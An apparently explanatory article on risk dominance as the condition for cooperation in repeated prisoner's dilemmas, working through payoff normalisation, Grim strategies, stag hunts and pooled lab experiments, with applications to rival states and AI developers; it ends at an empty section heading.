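# Risk Dominance as the Condition for Cooperation in Repeated Games, and What It Implies for Rival Governments

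## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the equilibrium condition

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. In the repeated version, the same two players meet round after round, so either can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. Economists use the repeated game to study how parties might keep to an arrangement that benefits them both when no court can enforce it, as when firms keep prices high or states limit their arms.

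Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing plans alone. Experiments show that this is not enough to make people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 studies with 2,415 subjects and found that cooperation becomes common only when it is also the better choice for a player who seriously doubts what the other will do. Rivals deciding whether to hold back from a surprise attack or a race to a powerful new technology usually have such doubts. A government may be sure that mutual restraint would hold once both sides had adopted it, and still have no idea whether its rival will adopt it.

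### The payoffs

Four payoffs define the game. T is the temptation payoff, for defecting on a player who cooperates. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, P is the punishment each gets when both defect, and S is the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a player who defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Experimenters often also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

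Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play several versions of the game for money. In one version, T was 50 points, R was 40, P was 25 and S was 12, with each point worth $0.006. In any round, defecting earned a subject 10 points more than cooperating if the partner cooperated, and 13 points more if the partner defected.

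To compare games with different payoffs, researchers subtract P from every payoff and divide the result by R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which is 15 points in this example. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, so two numbers describe the game. The temptation gain, g, is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, here 10/15, or about 0.67. The sucker's loss, ℓ, is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, here 13/15, or about 0.87.

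| A player's own choice | The other's choice | Payoff in points | Normalised payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R = 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S = 12 | −ℓ | −0.87 |
| Defect | Cooperate | T = 50 | 1 + g | 1.67 |
| Defect | Defect | P = 25 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling changes only the units and the zero point, so it should make no difference to a player who cares only about earnings. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked this in the pooled data and found that the factors the rescaling removes have no significant effect.

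Some rivalries between states have a different ordering of payoffs. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) describes two countries that dispute a patch of territory and must each decide whether to mobilise. If both mobilise, war is likely. If only one does, it takes the territory without a fight. When war is the worst outcome for both, a country that expects its rival to mobilise is better off standing down, and the game is called Chicken. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma when giving way is worse than fighting, because mobilising is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

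### Ending the game at random

If the players know which round is the last, reasoning backwards from it leads them to defect in every round. In the last round, there are no later rounds in which cooperation could be rewarded, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they know that cooperating in the round before won't be rewarded either, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. To study cooperation that depends on expected future rounds, an experimenter needs a game whose last round the players can't predict.

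Alvin Roth and J. Keith Murnighan introduced the usual solution in 1978. After each round, a random draw decides whether another follows. The chance that it does is the continuation probability, δ, which is constant and known to every subject. A full series of rounds between the same two players is one repeated game, or supergame. When it ends, the experimenter re-pairs the subjects and starts another. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, δ was 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others, and each subject played between 23 and 77 repeated games. The expected number of rounds per game is 1/(1 − δ), which is two when δ is 1/2 and four when δ is 3/4. The actual averages were 1.96 and 4.42.

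The probability of another round, δ, can also be read as a measure of patience. If a subject will earn 40 points in the next round only if that round takes place, those points are worth 40δ before the draw. The same 40 points two rounds away are worth 40δ². A player who was certain that the game would continue forever, but who valued each round at δ times the one before, would make the same calculation. A low δ can therefore represent either a player who cares little about later rounds or one who doubts that they will happen.

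The equivalence holds for subjects who are indifferent to risk and understand the odds. There is fairly good evidence that subjects do understand the odds. In an earlier experiment, Dal Bó asked subjects how many rounds they expected, and their guesses averaged 1.96 when the right answer was 2 and 3.81 when it was 4. Reinhard Selten and colleagues raised a harder objection, that nobody believes a laboratory session could go on forever. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that subjects need only think one more round is possible, but they accept that the δ subjects assume may differ from the δ in the instructions. They therefore trust comparisons between high and low values of δ more than any exact figure.

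Researchers have since used the same device in games about AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race that lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, the race continues after each round with probability 0.8, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan for what to do after any possible history of play. Most of the theory uses two very simple strategies. A player following Always Defect defects in every round, whatever the other player does. A player following Grim cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Grim is the natural test for cooperation because no strategy punishes a defection more severely, so if the prospect of facing Grim does not make a player cooperate, no milder punishment will.

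Suppose, then, that a player is certain that the other will play Grim. If she cooperates throughout, she earns 1 in every round that takes place, and her expected total is

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

If she defects at once, she earns 1 + g in the first round. The other player then defects for ever. Her best reply is to go on defecting too, which earns 0 in each later round, so her total is just 1 + g. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

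1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ (1 + g) − δ(1 + g). Taking 1 from each side and moving the δ term to the left gives δ(1 + g) ≥ g, and therefore

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

This is the equilibrium condition. In the example, g is 2/3, so the threshold is 0.4. The expected points are consistent with this. At δ = 1/2, a player facing Grim expects 80 points by always cooperating and 75 by defecting from the start. At δ = 1/4, the figures are about 53 and 58, so defecting earns more.

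Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help. The chance of another round never changes, so the player faces the same comparison each time. As Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) point out in *Facing the Grim Truth*, if cooperating is best in the first round, it is best in every later one. The threat behind Grim is also credible. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect from then on, and the best response to a player who always defects is to defect, so neither has a reason to stop punishing. Game theorists call an equilibrium like this one, in which every threat would be worth carrying out, subgame perfect.

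The sucker's loss, ℓ, does not appear in the condition because the derivation assumes that the other player is certain to begin by cooperating, so a cooperator never meets a defector. In the example S is 12 points. If it were minus 1,000, the threshold would still be 0.4, although few people would then open with cooperation against a stranger. Some more forgiving strategies for sustaining cooperation do have thresholds that depend on S. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) lists several for a game in which Grim requires a δ of only 0.35. One family of strategies, which consider only the previous round and sometimes overlook a defection, requires about 0.57. Those thresholds apply to particular strategies, whereas whether cooperation is possible in any equilibrium depends only on g and δ. Risk dominance, a stricter condition, also depends on ℓ.

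### Too many equilibria

Meeting the condition makes cooperation an equilibrium, but permanent defection remains an equilibrium, as it is at every value of δ. Against a player who always defects, cooperating in any round earns 12 points instead of 25 and doesn't change the opponent's later play, so the best reply is to defect in every round.

Many other equilibria lie between the two extremes. With δ at 3/4, the players in the example could take turns, one cooperating while the other defects, and average 31 points each. Or both could cooperate for three rounds and let the same player defect alone in every fourth, which gives that player an average of 42.5 points and the other 33. The second player still does better than the 25 points a round she would get after setting off permanent defection. Each pattern is an equilibrium as long as any departure from it sets off permanent defection.

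The general result is the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. In the example, a player can secure 25 points a round by always defecting. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than this minimum results from some equilibrium. The patience required varies from game to game. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that in the example, a δ of 1/2 is enough for all such pairs.

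In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) applied this reasoning to conflict between states. In a repeated game, the threat of later punishment enforces cooperation as a court would enforce a contract. He compared this threat to mutually assured destruction in the Cold War. It works only on players who care enough about later rounds, and he warned that "If you want peace now, you may well never get peace." In the example, no threat can make a player cooperate if their δ is below 0.4.

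Patience makes cooperation possible, but the theorem does not determine whether patient players will cooperate. Theorists have tried to narrow the set of equilibria by asking which strategies would survive evolution, and their answers conflict. Some found that under certain conditions only cooperative strategies are stable. Oscar Volij, using a different model of the players, found that the only stable strategy is to always defect. The same uncertainty arises when the players are learning algorithms. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the discount factor determines whether the threat of punishment can deter defection, but a finding that algorithms cooperated is evidence about the learning rule that selected the equilibrium, not about the game.

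Applied work has usually avoided this problem by assuming that players will cooperate whenever cooperation can be an equilibrium, which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe as common practice. They cite Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook. In discussing firms that collude on prices without an explicit agreement, Tirole presented it as a natural method to assume that the firms settle on an equilibrium such that no other equilibrium would be better for all of them. The assumption has some appeal, since players who can see that they would both gain from cooperating have good reason to look for a way to do it, but it is a guess about behaviour that no part of the theory supports. Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 prize with Aumann, had argued in 1960 that pure deduction could not settle such questions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes his description of the choice among equilibria as "an area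 where experimental psychology can contribute to game theory".

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI developers that choose how fast to advance while a shared risk of disaster grows with the gap between their capabilities and the state of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study when the risk is low, holding back is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If they do, two governments in that middle range that agreed entirely about the danger could either race or hold back, depending on what each expected of the other.

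## What risk dominance adds to the equilibrium condition

The equilibrium condition assumes that the other player will cooperate, so it doesn't help a player who is unsure whether they will. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to compare two equilibria without that assumption. The risk-dominant strategy is the one of the two equilibrium strategies that has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to play either.

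### Two hunters

The comparison is easiest to follow in a game played only once. In a story from Rousseau, hunters can work together to catch a stag, or each can catch hares without help. A hunter who waits for the stag gets nothing if the others leave. Game theorists call this the stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Van Damme and Carlsson note in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993) that scholars of international relations know a similar model as the security dilemma.

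Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, use a two-player version with payoffs that appear in many textbooks:

| A player's own choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hare | 8 | 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hare would get 8 instead of 9. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag would get nothing instead of 7. If a hunter thinks the other is equally likely to do either, stag is worth 4.5 on average and hare 7.5, so hare is risk dominant. Stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 87.5% sure that the other will hunt stag too.

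Harsanyi and Selten had an equivalent test for two-player games like this one. It takes what each player would lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. The product is 7 × 7 = 49 for hare and 1 × 1 = 1 for stag, so hare is risk dominant.

Both hunters would still prefer the stag equilibrium, which gives them 9 each instead of 7. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for everyone, so in this game payoff dominance favours stag and risk dominance favours hare. A reasonable argument for following payoff dominance is that the hunters would agree on stag if they could talk, and since both know this, they can act on it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. Their counterexample is a bet in which you win $10,000 if a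 stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both of you gain if both accept, yet van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate, even after discussing it with the stranger.

Robert Aumann used the 9-8-7-0 game in 1990 to question whether talking would help. A hunter who intends to catch hares still gains if the other hunts stag, because he gets 8 instead of 7. He would promise to hunt stag whatever he meant to do, so the other hunter learns nothing from the promise.

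In their 1988 theory, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first when the two criteria disagreed, although they knew the justification was questionable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their ranking would select cooperation whenever it was an equilibrium, and the sucker's loss would again make no difference. Economists who apply risk dominance to the repeated game take the criterion from the 1988 theory but drop the priority of payoff dominance. Harsanyi put risk dominance first in a 1995 theory.

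Risk dominance is also different from risk aversion. The hunter who compared 4.5 with 7.5 was looking only at averages and had no dislike of gambling. Doubt about the other hunter, or strategic uncertainty, makes stag unattractive. A player who dislikes gambles will want even more assurance before choosing stag, but risk aversion doesn't seem to account for much of what people do in stag hunts. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, examined eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects and ran a new one. Some of the sessions paid subjects in chances to win a prize, which is meant to make even a risk-averse person maximise expected points, and these subjects made the same choices as the other subjects.

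### From the stag hunt to the repeated game

An early version of *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Spagnolo and Blonski, 2001) applied risk dominance to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and reported that defection risk-dominates cooperation in a significant share of the cases where cooperation is an equilibrium. The examples include price-fixing between two firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce.

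The comparison uses a simplified game in which each player chooses once, at the start, between two strategies, Grim and Always Defect. The table gives the expected total payoff for each combination, in the normalised units used above.

| A player's own strategy | The other plays Grim | The other plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

A Grim player who meets Always Defect loses ℓ in the first round, then defects and earns 0 in every later round. If 1/(1 − δ) is greater than 1 + g, each player does best by matching the other's strategy, and the reduced game is a stag hunt with Grim as stag. This inequality is the equilibrium condition, except that the equilibrium condition also allows the two sides to be equal. If 1/(1 − δ) is less than 1 + g, Always Defect is better against both strategies, and the reduced game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

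Now let the other player be equally likely to choose either strategy. Grim does at least as well as Always Defect when

½ × 1/(1 − δ) − ½ × ℓ ≥ ½ × (1 + g) + ½ × 0.

Doubling both sides and moving ℓ to the right gives

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + ℓ,

and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

This condition has the same form as the equilibrium condition, δ ≥ g/(1 + g), with g + ℓ in place of g. Since x/(1 + x) rises with x, and ℓ is positive in a prisoner's dilemma, the risk-dominance threshold is always higher. The gap is ℓ/[(1 + g)(1 + g + ℓ)].

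In the example from the previous section, g is about 0.67 and ℓ about 0.87. The equilibrium threshold for δ is 0.40 and the risk-dominance threshold is about 0.61. Since 1/(1 − δ) is the expected number of rounds, cooperation is an equilibrium if the players expect at least 1.67 rounds, and risk dominant if they expect at least 2.53. When δ is 1/2, the game lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation is an equilibrium but is not risk dominant.

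The sucker's payoff of minus 1,000 points left the equilibrium threshold at 0.4, but it raises ℓ to about 68. Cooperation then becomes risk dominant only when δ reaches about 0.986, or an expected 70 rounds.

### Required confidence

Risk dominance gives a yes-or-no answer for one particular belief. It is often more useful to know how confident a player would have to be before cooperating paid. Call the probability that the other player chooses Grim p. Then Grim is at least as good as Always Defect when

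p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

Collecting the terms in p gives p × [1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g) + ℓ] ≥ ℓ. Dividing by the bracket, then multiplying top and bottom by 1 − δ, gives

p ≥ (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

The right-hand side is the required confidence. Researchers call it the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect, or SizeBAD, because it is the share of possible beliefs under which defecting is the better choice.

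The formula compares the losses from two mistakes. A player who defects against Grim misses a net gain of G = 1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g), and a player who cooperates against Always Defect loses ℓ. The required confidence that the other will cooperate is ℓ/(ℓ + G). It equals one half exactly when G = ℓ, or 1/(1 − δ) = 1 + g + ℓ, which is the risk-dominance threshold. If G is larger than ℓ, it can be worth cooperating even when a player thinks the other will probably defect.

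With δ at 1/2, cooperating with a Grim player earns 80 points and defecting earns 75, so cooperation gains 5. Against Always Defect, Grim earns 37 and defecting earns 50, a loss of 13. The required confidence that the other player is playing Grim is therefore 13/18, or about 72%. Raising δ to 3/4, which lengthens the expected future, leaves the loss at 13 points but raises the gain to 35, because two cooperators expect 160 points and a defector facing Grim expects 125. The required confidence falls to 13/48, or about 27%.

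Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated the same quantities for all six versions of the game in their 2011 experiment, which combined two values of δ with three values of the reward R:

| Reward R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Required confidence, δ = 1/2 | Required confidence, δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Cooperating never pays | 81% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 27% |
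| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 16% |

When cooperation isn't an equilibrium, economists set the required confidence at 100% by convention, since no belief about the other player justifies cooperating. Once cooperation is an equilibrium, the required confidence falls as δ rises and approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

Ranking games by how far δ exceeds the equilibrium threshold can give a different order from ranking them by required confidence. With R at 48 and δ at 1/2, the margin is 0.42. With R at 40 and δ at 3/4, it is only 0.35, yet the second game requires less confidence, 27% against 38%. The distance from δ to the risk-dominance threshold, unlike the distance to the equilibrium threshold, takes account of ℓ. Even so, as Dal Bó and Fréchette point out in their survey, there is no particular reason to measure robustness in units of δ rather than g or ℓ, which might give yet another order.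 Required confidence avoids this choice by measuring robustness in terms of players' doubt about whether the other will cooperate.

### A threshold from axioms

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same threshold by a different route. They listed properties that a reasonable criterion for cooperation should have and proved that only one criterion has them all. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, gives a short summary of their five axioms:

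1. Rescaling the payoffs makes no difference.
2. A higher δ favours cooperation.
3. Cooperation disappears if the sucker's payoff becomes bad enough.
4. Whether players cooperate depends on a sum of separate terms for R − P, T − R and P − S.
5. T − R and P − S, the gain from exploiting a cooperator and the loss from being exploited, carry the same weight.

The third axiom is hard to object to, and the equilibrium condition fails it. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* starts from a different theory of strategic risk and also finds that a change in the sucker's payoff should change how often players cooperate.

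The fifth axiom is less innocent. The condition for Grim to be worthwhile at any belief p can be rearranged as

pg + (1 − p)ℓ ≤ pδ/(1 − δ).

The temptation gain has weight p and the sucker's loss has weight 1 − p, so they have equal weight only when p is one half. The equal-weight axiom therefore has the same effect as assuming an even chance, and anyone who finds that assumption arbitrary has as much reason to question the axiom. The first four axioms also allow other weights, which would give higher or lower thresholds.

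### Why an even chance?

Harsanyi and Selten imagined an outside observer who knows that each player has some belief about how likely the other is to cooperate, but doesn't know what that belief is. The observer treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and works out what each player would do. This differs from simply assuming that each player gives the other a 50% chance of cooperating.

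In the example with δ at 3/4, Grim is the best choice for any player who believes the other will choose it with probability above 27%. The observer therefore expects each player to choose Grim with probability 73%. A player who adopts this forecast of the other chooses Grim, because 73% exceeds the required confidence of 27%. With δ at 1/2, the required confidence is 72% and the forecast is only 28%, so she defects. In general, the forecast is one minus the required confidence, so it is high enough only if the required confidence is below one half. This makes one half the threshold without requiring any player to believe that the other is equally likely to choose Grim or defect.

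The weak point is the assumption that every belief is equally likely, since a player who has dealt with the same opponent for years has better information than the observer. Van Damme and Carlsson describe selection rules of this kind as "somewhat ad hoc" and prefer to derive the rule from slight uncertainty about the payoffs. This approach, known as global games, gives the same answer when two players each have two choices.

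The simple test is better supported for two rivals than for three, because the methods for determining risk dominance can give different answers when there are more than two players. Suppose three hunters catch a stag worth 1 to each only if all three take part, and a hunter can always get x by catching hares. By Harsanyi and Selten's method, hunting stag is risk dominant if x is below about 0.38. By Güth's method, the limit is 0.5 for any number of hunters.

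Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, makes the belief a variable. For any p, cooperating pays when

δ ≥ [pg + (1 − p)ℓ] / [p(1 + g) + (1 − p)ℓ].

Setting p to 1 gives the equilibrium condition, and setting it to 0.5 gives risk dominance. Andres argues that an even chance suits players who cannot communicate. Players who can first agree to cooperate will be more confident but still not certain, so he suggests 0.9 for them. In the example, this lowers the threshold for δ from 0.61 to 0.43, close to the 0.40 that certainty would give. A suspicious player who put the chance of cooperation at 0.25 would need a δ of about 0.77. The choice of one half therefore matters a good deal for which games meet the condition, but the confidence each game requires does not depend on the player's belief.

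### Two strategies out of infinitely many

The analysis considers only two of a repeated game's infinitely many strategies, partly because Harsanyi and Selten's full definition of risk dominance applies only to finite games. Their definition includes a procedure by which players gradually adjust their beliefs until they settle on an equilibrium. Blonski and Spagnolo explain that this procedure can't simply be extended to infinite games because it relies on following a single continuous path from the initial beliefs to an equilibrium. In infinite games, equilibria can lie arbitrarily close together, and there may be many such paths or none.

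They also chose these two for positive reasons. Always Defect is the safe strategy, because a player who uses it can never receive the sucker's payoff. Grim is the least risky way to cooperate. Against a cooperative strategy, it earns the same as any other cooperative strategy would, since both players cooperate throughout. Against Always Defect, it loses ℓ once, and any strategy that opens with cooperation loses at least that much. So if Grim fails the test, every other cooperative strategy fails it too.

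Replacing Grim with Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, leaves all four totals in the table the same. A more forgiving strategy, Tit for Two Tats, does worse because it defects only after two defections in a row, so Always Defect exploits it in both of the first two rounds. The test then becomes δ² ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), and the threshold in the example rises from 0.61 to 0.78. The usual condition is therefore the most favourable one for cooperation, and players who want to allow for accidents need a higher δ than it indicates.

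A third strategy might also change the comparison between the first two, as happens in some finite games. Blonski and Spagnolo reply that against any mixture of a cooperative strategy and Always Defect, either Grim or Always Defect is a best response. This answers the objection for a player who is sure that the opponent is using one of the two strategies in the mixture, but not for a player who suspects something else, such as an opponent who will defect at first to be safe and then cooperate if the other side does.

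Experiments give the simplification some support. Dal Bó and Fréchette tested six strategies against their experienced subjects' choices and found that Always Defect and Tit for Tat alone could account for 80% of the data. Since Tit for Tat and Grim give the same threshold, this pair is close to the one in the two-strategy game.

Breitmoser reads the evidence differently. He re-examined about 37,000 decisions by 748 subjects in four experiments, including that one. On average, subjects cooperated about 90% of the time after mutual cooperation and 10% after mutual defection. After a round in which only one player had cooperated, they cooperated about 30% of the time, and which player had cooperated generally made little difference. Breitmoser calls this pattern Semi-Grim. A Tit for Tat player, by contrast, would always cooperate if the other player had cooperated and never if the other had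 defected. Of the 17 treatments with enough cooperation to analyse, four showed a significant difference in cooperation depending on who had defected, and all four were from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment.

Breitmoser's more surprising result concerns equilibria in which both players follow a Semi-Grim rule and each is indifferent between cooperating and defecting after any possible round. Because of this indifference, neither player needs a belief about what the other remembers of the previous round. He proved that such an equilibrium exists if and only if δ is at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

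The threshold can be derived from the simplest case, in which players always cooperate after mutual cooperation and never after mutual defection. Let M be the present value of reaching the next round with exactly one player having just cooperated. After mutual defection, a player who cooperates loses ℓ now and gains M, while one who defects gets 0, so a player is indifferent only if M = ℓ. After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 1 + g + M, so a player is indifferent only if M = 1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g). Both equations can hold only if 1/(1 − δ) = 1 + g + ℓ. In the example, δ is then about 0.61, and players cooperate 57% of the time after a round in which only one of them cooperated.

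This derivation uses neither Grim nor an even chance, so it partly answers both objections. It is less convincing as an account of behaviour. When Breitmoser also required the equilibrium to survive small random changes in payoffs, the equilibrium implied that cooperation after mutual cooperation should become less frequent as δ rose, but in the data it became more frequent. Subjects also followed the Semi-Grim pattern on average in games below the threshold, where the equilibrium does not exist.

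## What the pooled experiments found

The equilibrium condition and risk dominance give different results only when δ lies between their thresholds, where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant. To find out which condition describes behaviour, experimenters have to let people play games in that range until their choices settle, as two experiments published in 2011 did.

### Two experiments that set the conditions apart

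Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested six versions of the game, which fall on different sides of the thresholds. They ran three sessions of each version, with 12 to 20 students per session. Each session ended when the repeated game under way at 50 minutes finished. Students earned about $26 on average. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a repeated game.

| Version | Conditions cooperation meets | Required confidence | First repeated game | All repeated games |
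|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 1/2 | Neither | Cooperating never pays | 34% | 10% |
| R = 40, δ = 1/2 | Equilibrium only | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| R = 32, δ = 3/4 | Equilibrium only | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| R = 48, δ = 1/2 | Both | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| R = 40, δ = 3/4 | Both | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| R = 48, δ = 3/4 | Both | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Beginners' choices had little to do with either condition. With R at 40, they cooperated more often when the game was likely to be short (54%) than when it was likely to be long (37%). But over whole sessions, the cooperation rate was 19% when games were likely to be short and 61% when they were likely to be long.

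Dal Bó and Fréchette grouped repeated games by how many rounds the subjects had already played. Among games that began in the first ten rounds of a session, 29% of subjects opened with cooperation when it was not an equilibrium, 31% when it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 47% when it was both. Among games that began between the 111th and 120th rounds, the figures were 6%, 22% and 71%. Practice therefore reduced cooperation when it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and raised it when it was both. Counting cooperation in every round of a game, instead of only the first, gives nearly the same figures for the later games.

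Blonski and colleagues tested the threshold they had derived from axioms by varying the sucker's loss, ℓ, which affects risk dominance but not the equilibrium condition. Two versions of their game had a δ of 3/4 and a g of 1, so the equilibrium threshold was 0.5 in both. The risk-dominance threshold was 0.67 in the version where ℓ was 1 and 0.9 in the version where ℓ was 8. Breitmoser re-analysed the second half of the sessions and found that 35% of subjects opened with cooperation when ℓ was 1 and only 4% when it was 8.

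The two conditions give opposite predictions for another pair of versions, also with δ at 3/4. In the first, with g at 0.5 and ℓ at 3.5, the equilibrium threshold is only 0.33, but the risk-dominance threshold is 0.8. In the second, with g at 0.83 and ℓ at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.45 and 0.57. The equilibrium condition therefore predicts more cooperation in the first game, but Breitmoser's figures show cooperation rates of 15% in the first and 60% in the second. The groups are small, with about 40 subjects each, but the differences are large. Blonski and colleagues concluded that wherever the two thresholds implied different changes in cooperation, behaviour followed their risk-dominance threshold.

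### What the subjects were playing

A subject who defects in the first round may intend to defect throughout or may be waiting to see what the other player does, so the first choice alone is not enough to identify the subject's strategy. To estimate the strategies, Dal Bó and Fréchette listed candidates and assumed that each subject followed one of them with occasional mistakes. They then calculated which mix of strategies made the observed choices most likely, using only games from late in the sessions.

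In their later survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates from a longer list of 11 strategies. The estimated share of subjects playing Always Defect was:

| Payoffs | δ = 1/2 | δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 32 (g = 2.57, ℓ = 1.86) | 91% | 66% |
| R = 40 (g = 0.67, ℓ = 0.87) | 76% | 11% |
| R = 48 (g = 0.09, ℓ = 0.57) | 49% | 0% |

With R at 40, raising δ cut the share of subjects who always defected from 76% to 11%. Cooperation was an equilibrium at both values of δ, so the equilibrium condition cannot explain the fall. The risk-dominance threshold, 0.61, lies between the two values. With R at 32, raising δ to 3/4 put it above the equilibrium threshold of 0.72 but below the risk-dominance threshold of 0.82, and two thirds of the subjects still always defected.

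In the original 2011 estimates, which used a list of six strategies, the share of subjects playing Always Defect fell from 78% to 11% with R at 40. The length of the list therefore makes little difference to that result, but it considerably changes the estimates of what replaced Always Defect. With the shorter list, almost all the remaining subjects were divided fairly evenly among unconditional cooperation, Grim and Tit for Tat. With the longer list, the estimated shares were zero for unconditional cooperation, 4% for Grim and 21% for Tit for Tat, and more than half the subjects were assigned to less familiar strategies.

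Dal Bó and Fréchette also ran an experiment in which subjects wrote down their plans, so the researchers did not have to infer them. With the R = 32 payoffs, 53% chose Always Defect when δ was 1/2 and 47% when it was 3/4, so crossing the equilibrium threshold made little difference. At 0.9, above the risk-dominance threshold, only 14% chose it. The share was 22% at 0.95, but the survey has only 36 subjects at that value.

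Breitmoser offers a rival account of these strategies, in which players randomise after a round where only one of them cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five simple strategies without randomising exactly match 84% of play after the fourth repeated game, excluding games that ended after one round. This is limited evidence against Breitmoser's account, because the average game in their data lasted about three rounds, and many strategies look alike over so few rounds. They disagree about what people do after a defection, but Breitmoser agrees that first-round cooperation starts to rise sharply around the risk-dominance threshold.

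### Fifteen studies together

A single experiment's result could be due to its particular instructions, students or payoffs, so Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled and analysed the raw data from 15 papers. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects in 32 versions of the game, each with a different combination of δ, g and ℓ.

They included every economics paper they knew of that met several conditions. The game had to be a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, played either once or with a constant chance of another round. Each pair had to stay together until its repeated game ended, and each player had to see exactly what the other had done. The paper also had to have appeared before 2014 or be one of their own, and the data had to be available. If the game changed partway through a session, they kept only the data from before the change. They concentrated on first-round choices because repeated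 games differ in length and later choices depend on what has already happened.

| Repeated game | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium | Not risk dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34.34% | 51.23% | 35.64% | 54.22% |
| 7th | 13.86% | 48.83% | 16.10% | 55.88% |
| 15th | 16.67% | 53.05% | 20.33% | 63.06% |

The seventh game is the last that subjects reached in all 32 versions. The figures for the 15th come from 1,030 subjects in 14 versions, so some of the change between the last two rows might reflect a difference in who was playing. In an appendix, Dal Bó and Fréchette follow only the sessions that lasted at least 15 games. In those sessions, cooperation fell from 44% in the first game to 20% in the 15th where it was not risk dominant, and rose from 56% to 63% where it was. The gap widened mostly because people cooperated less in the games where cooperation was not risk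 dominant.

The effect of experience also explains why research before 2000 found so little effect from a longer expected future. In the first experiments with random endings, subjects played one repeated game per version against a programmed opponent, and a longer expected future raised cooperation only modestly. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to estimate how much subjects in the 1978 experiment would have cooperated with more practice. They estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 13 percentage points to cooperation in the first repeated game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the 15th.

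These results call for some caution because the two economists who pooled the data also produced much of it. One or both of them co-wrote 40% of the papers, and those papers supplied 73% of the subjects and 67% of the choices. When they repeated the analysis without their own work, the cooperation rate in the 15th game was 30.95% where cooperation was not risk dominant and 61.84% where it was. The rate was 21.43% where cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 58.98% where it could.

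The direction is the same, but it rests on only the 270 subjects in six versions that remain. The group sizes imply that 30.95% is 13 people out of 42 and 21.43% is three out of 14. The seventh game is a better test, with 641 subjects in 16 versions. In data from other researchers alone, 23% cooperated in versions of that game where cooperation was not risk dominant, and 56% cooperated where it was.

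### Between the two thresholds

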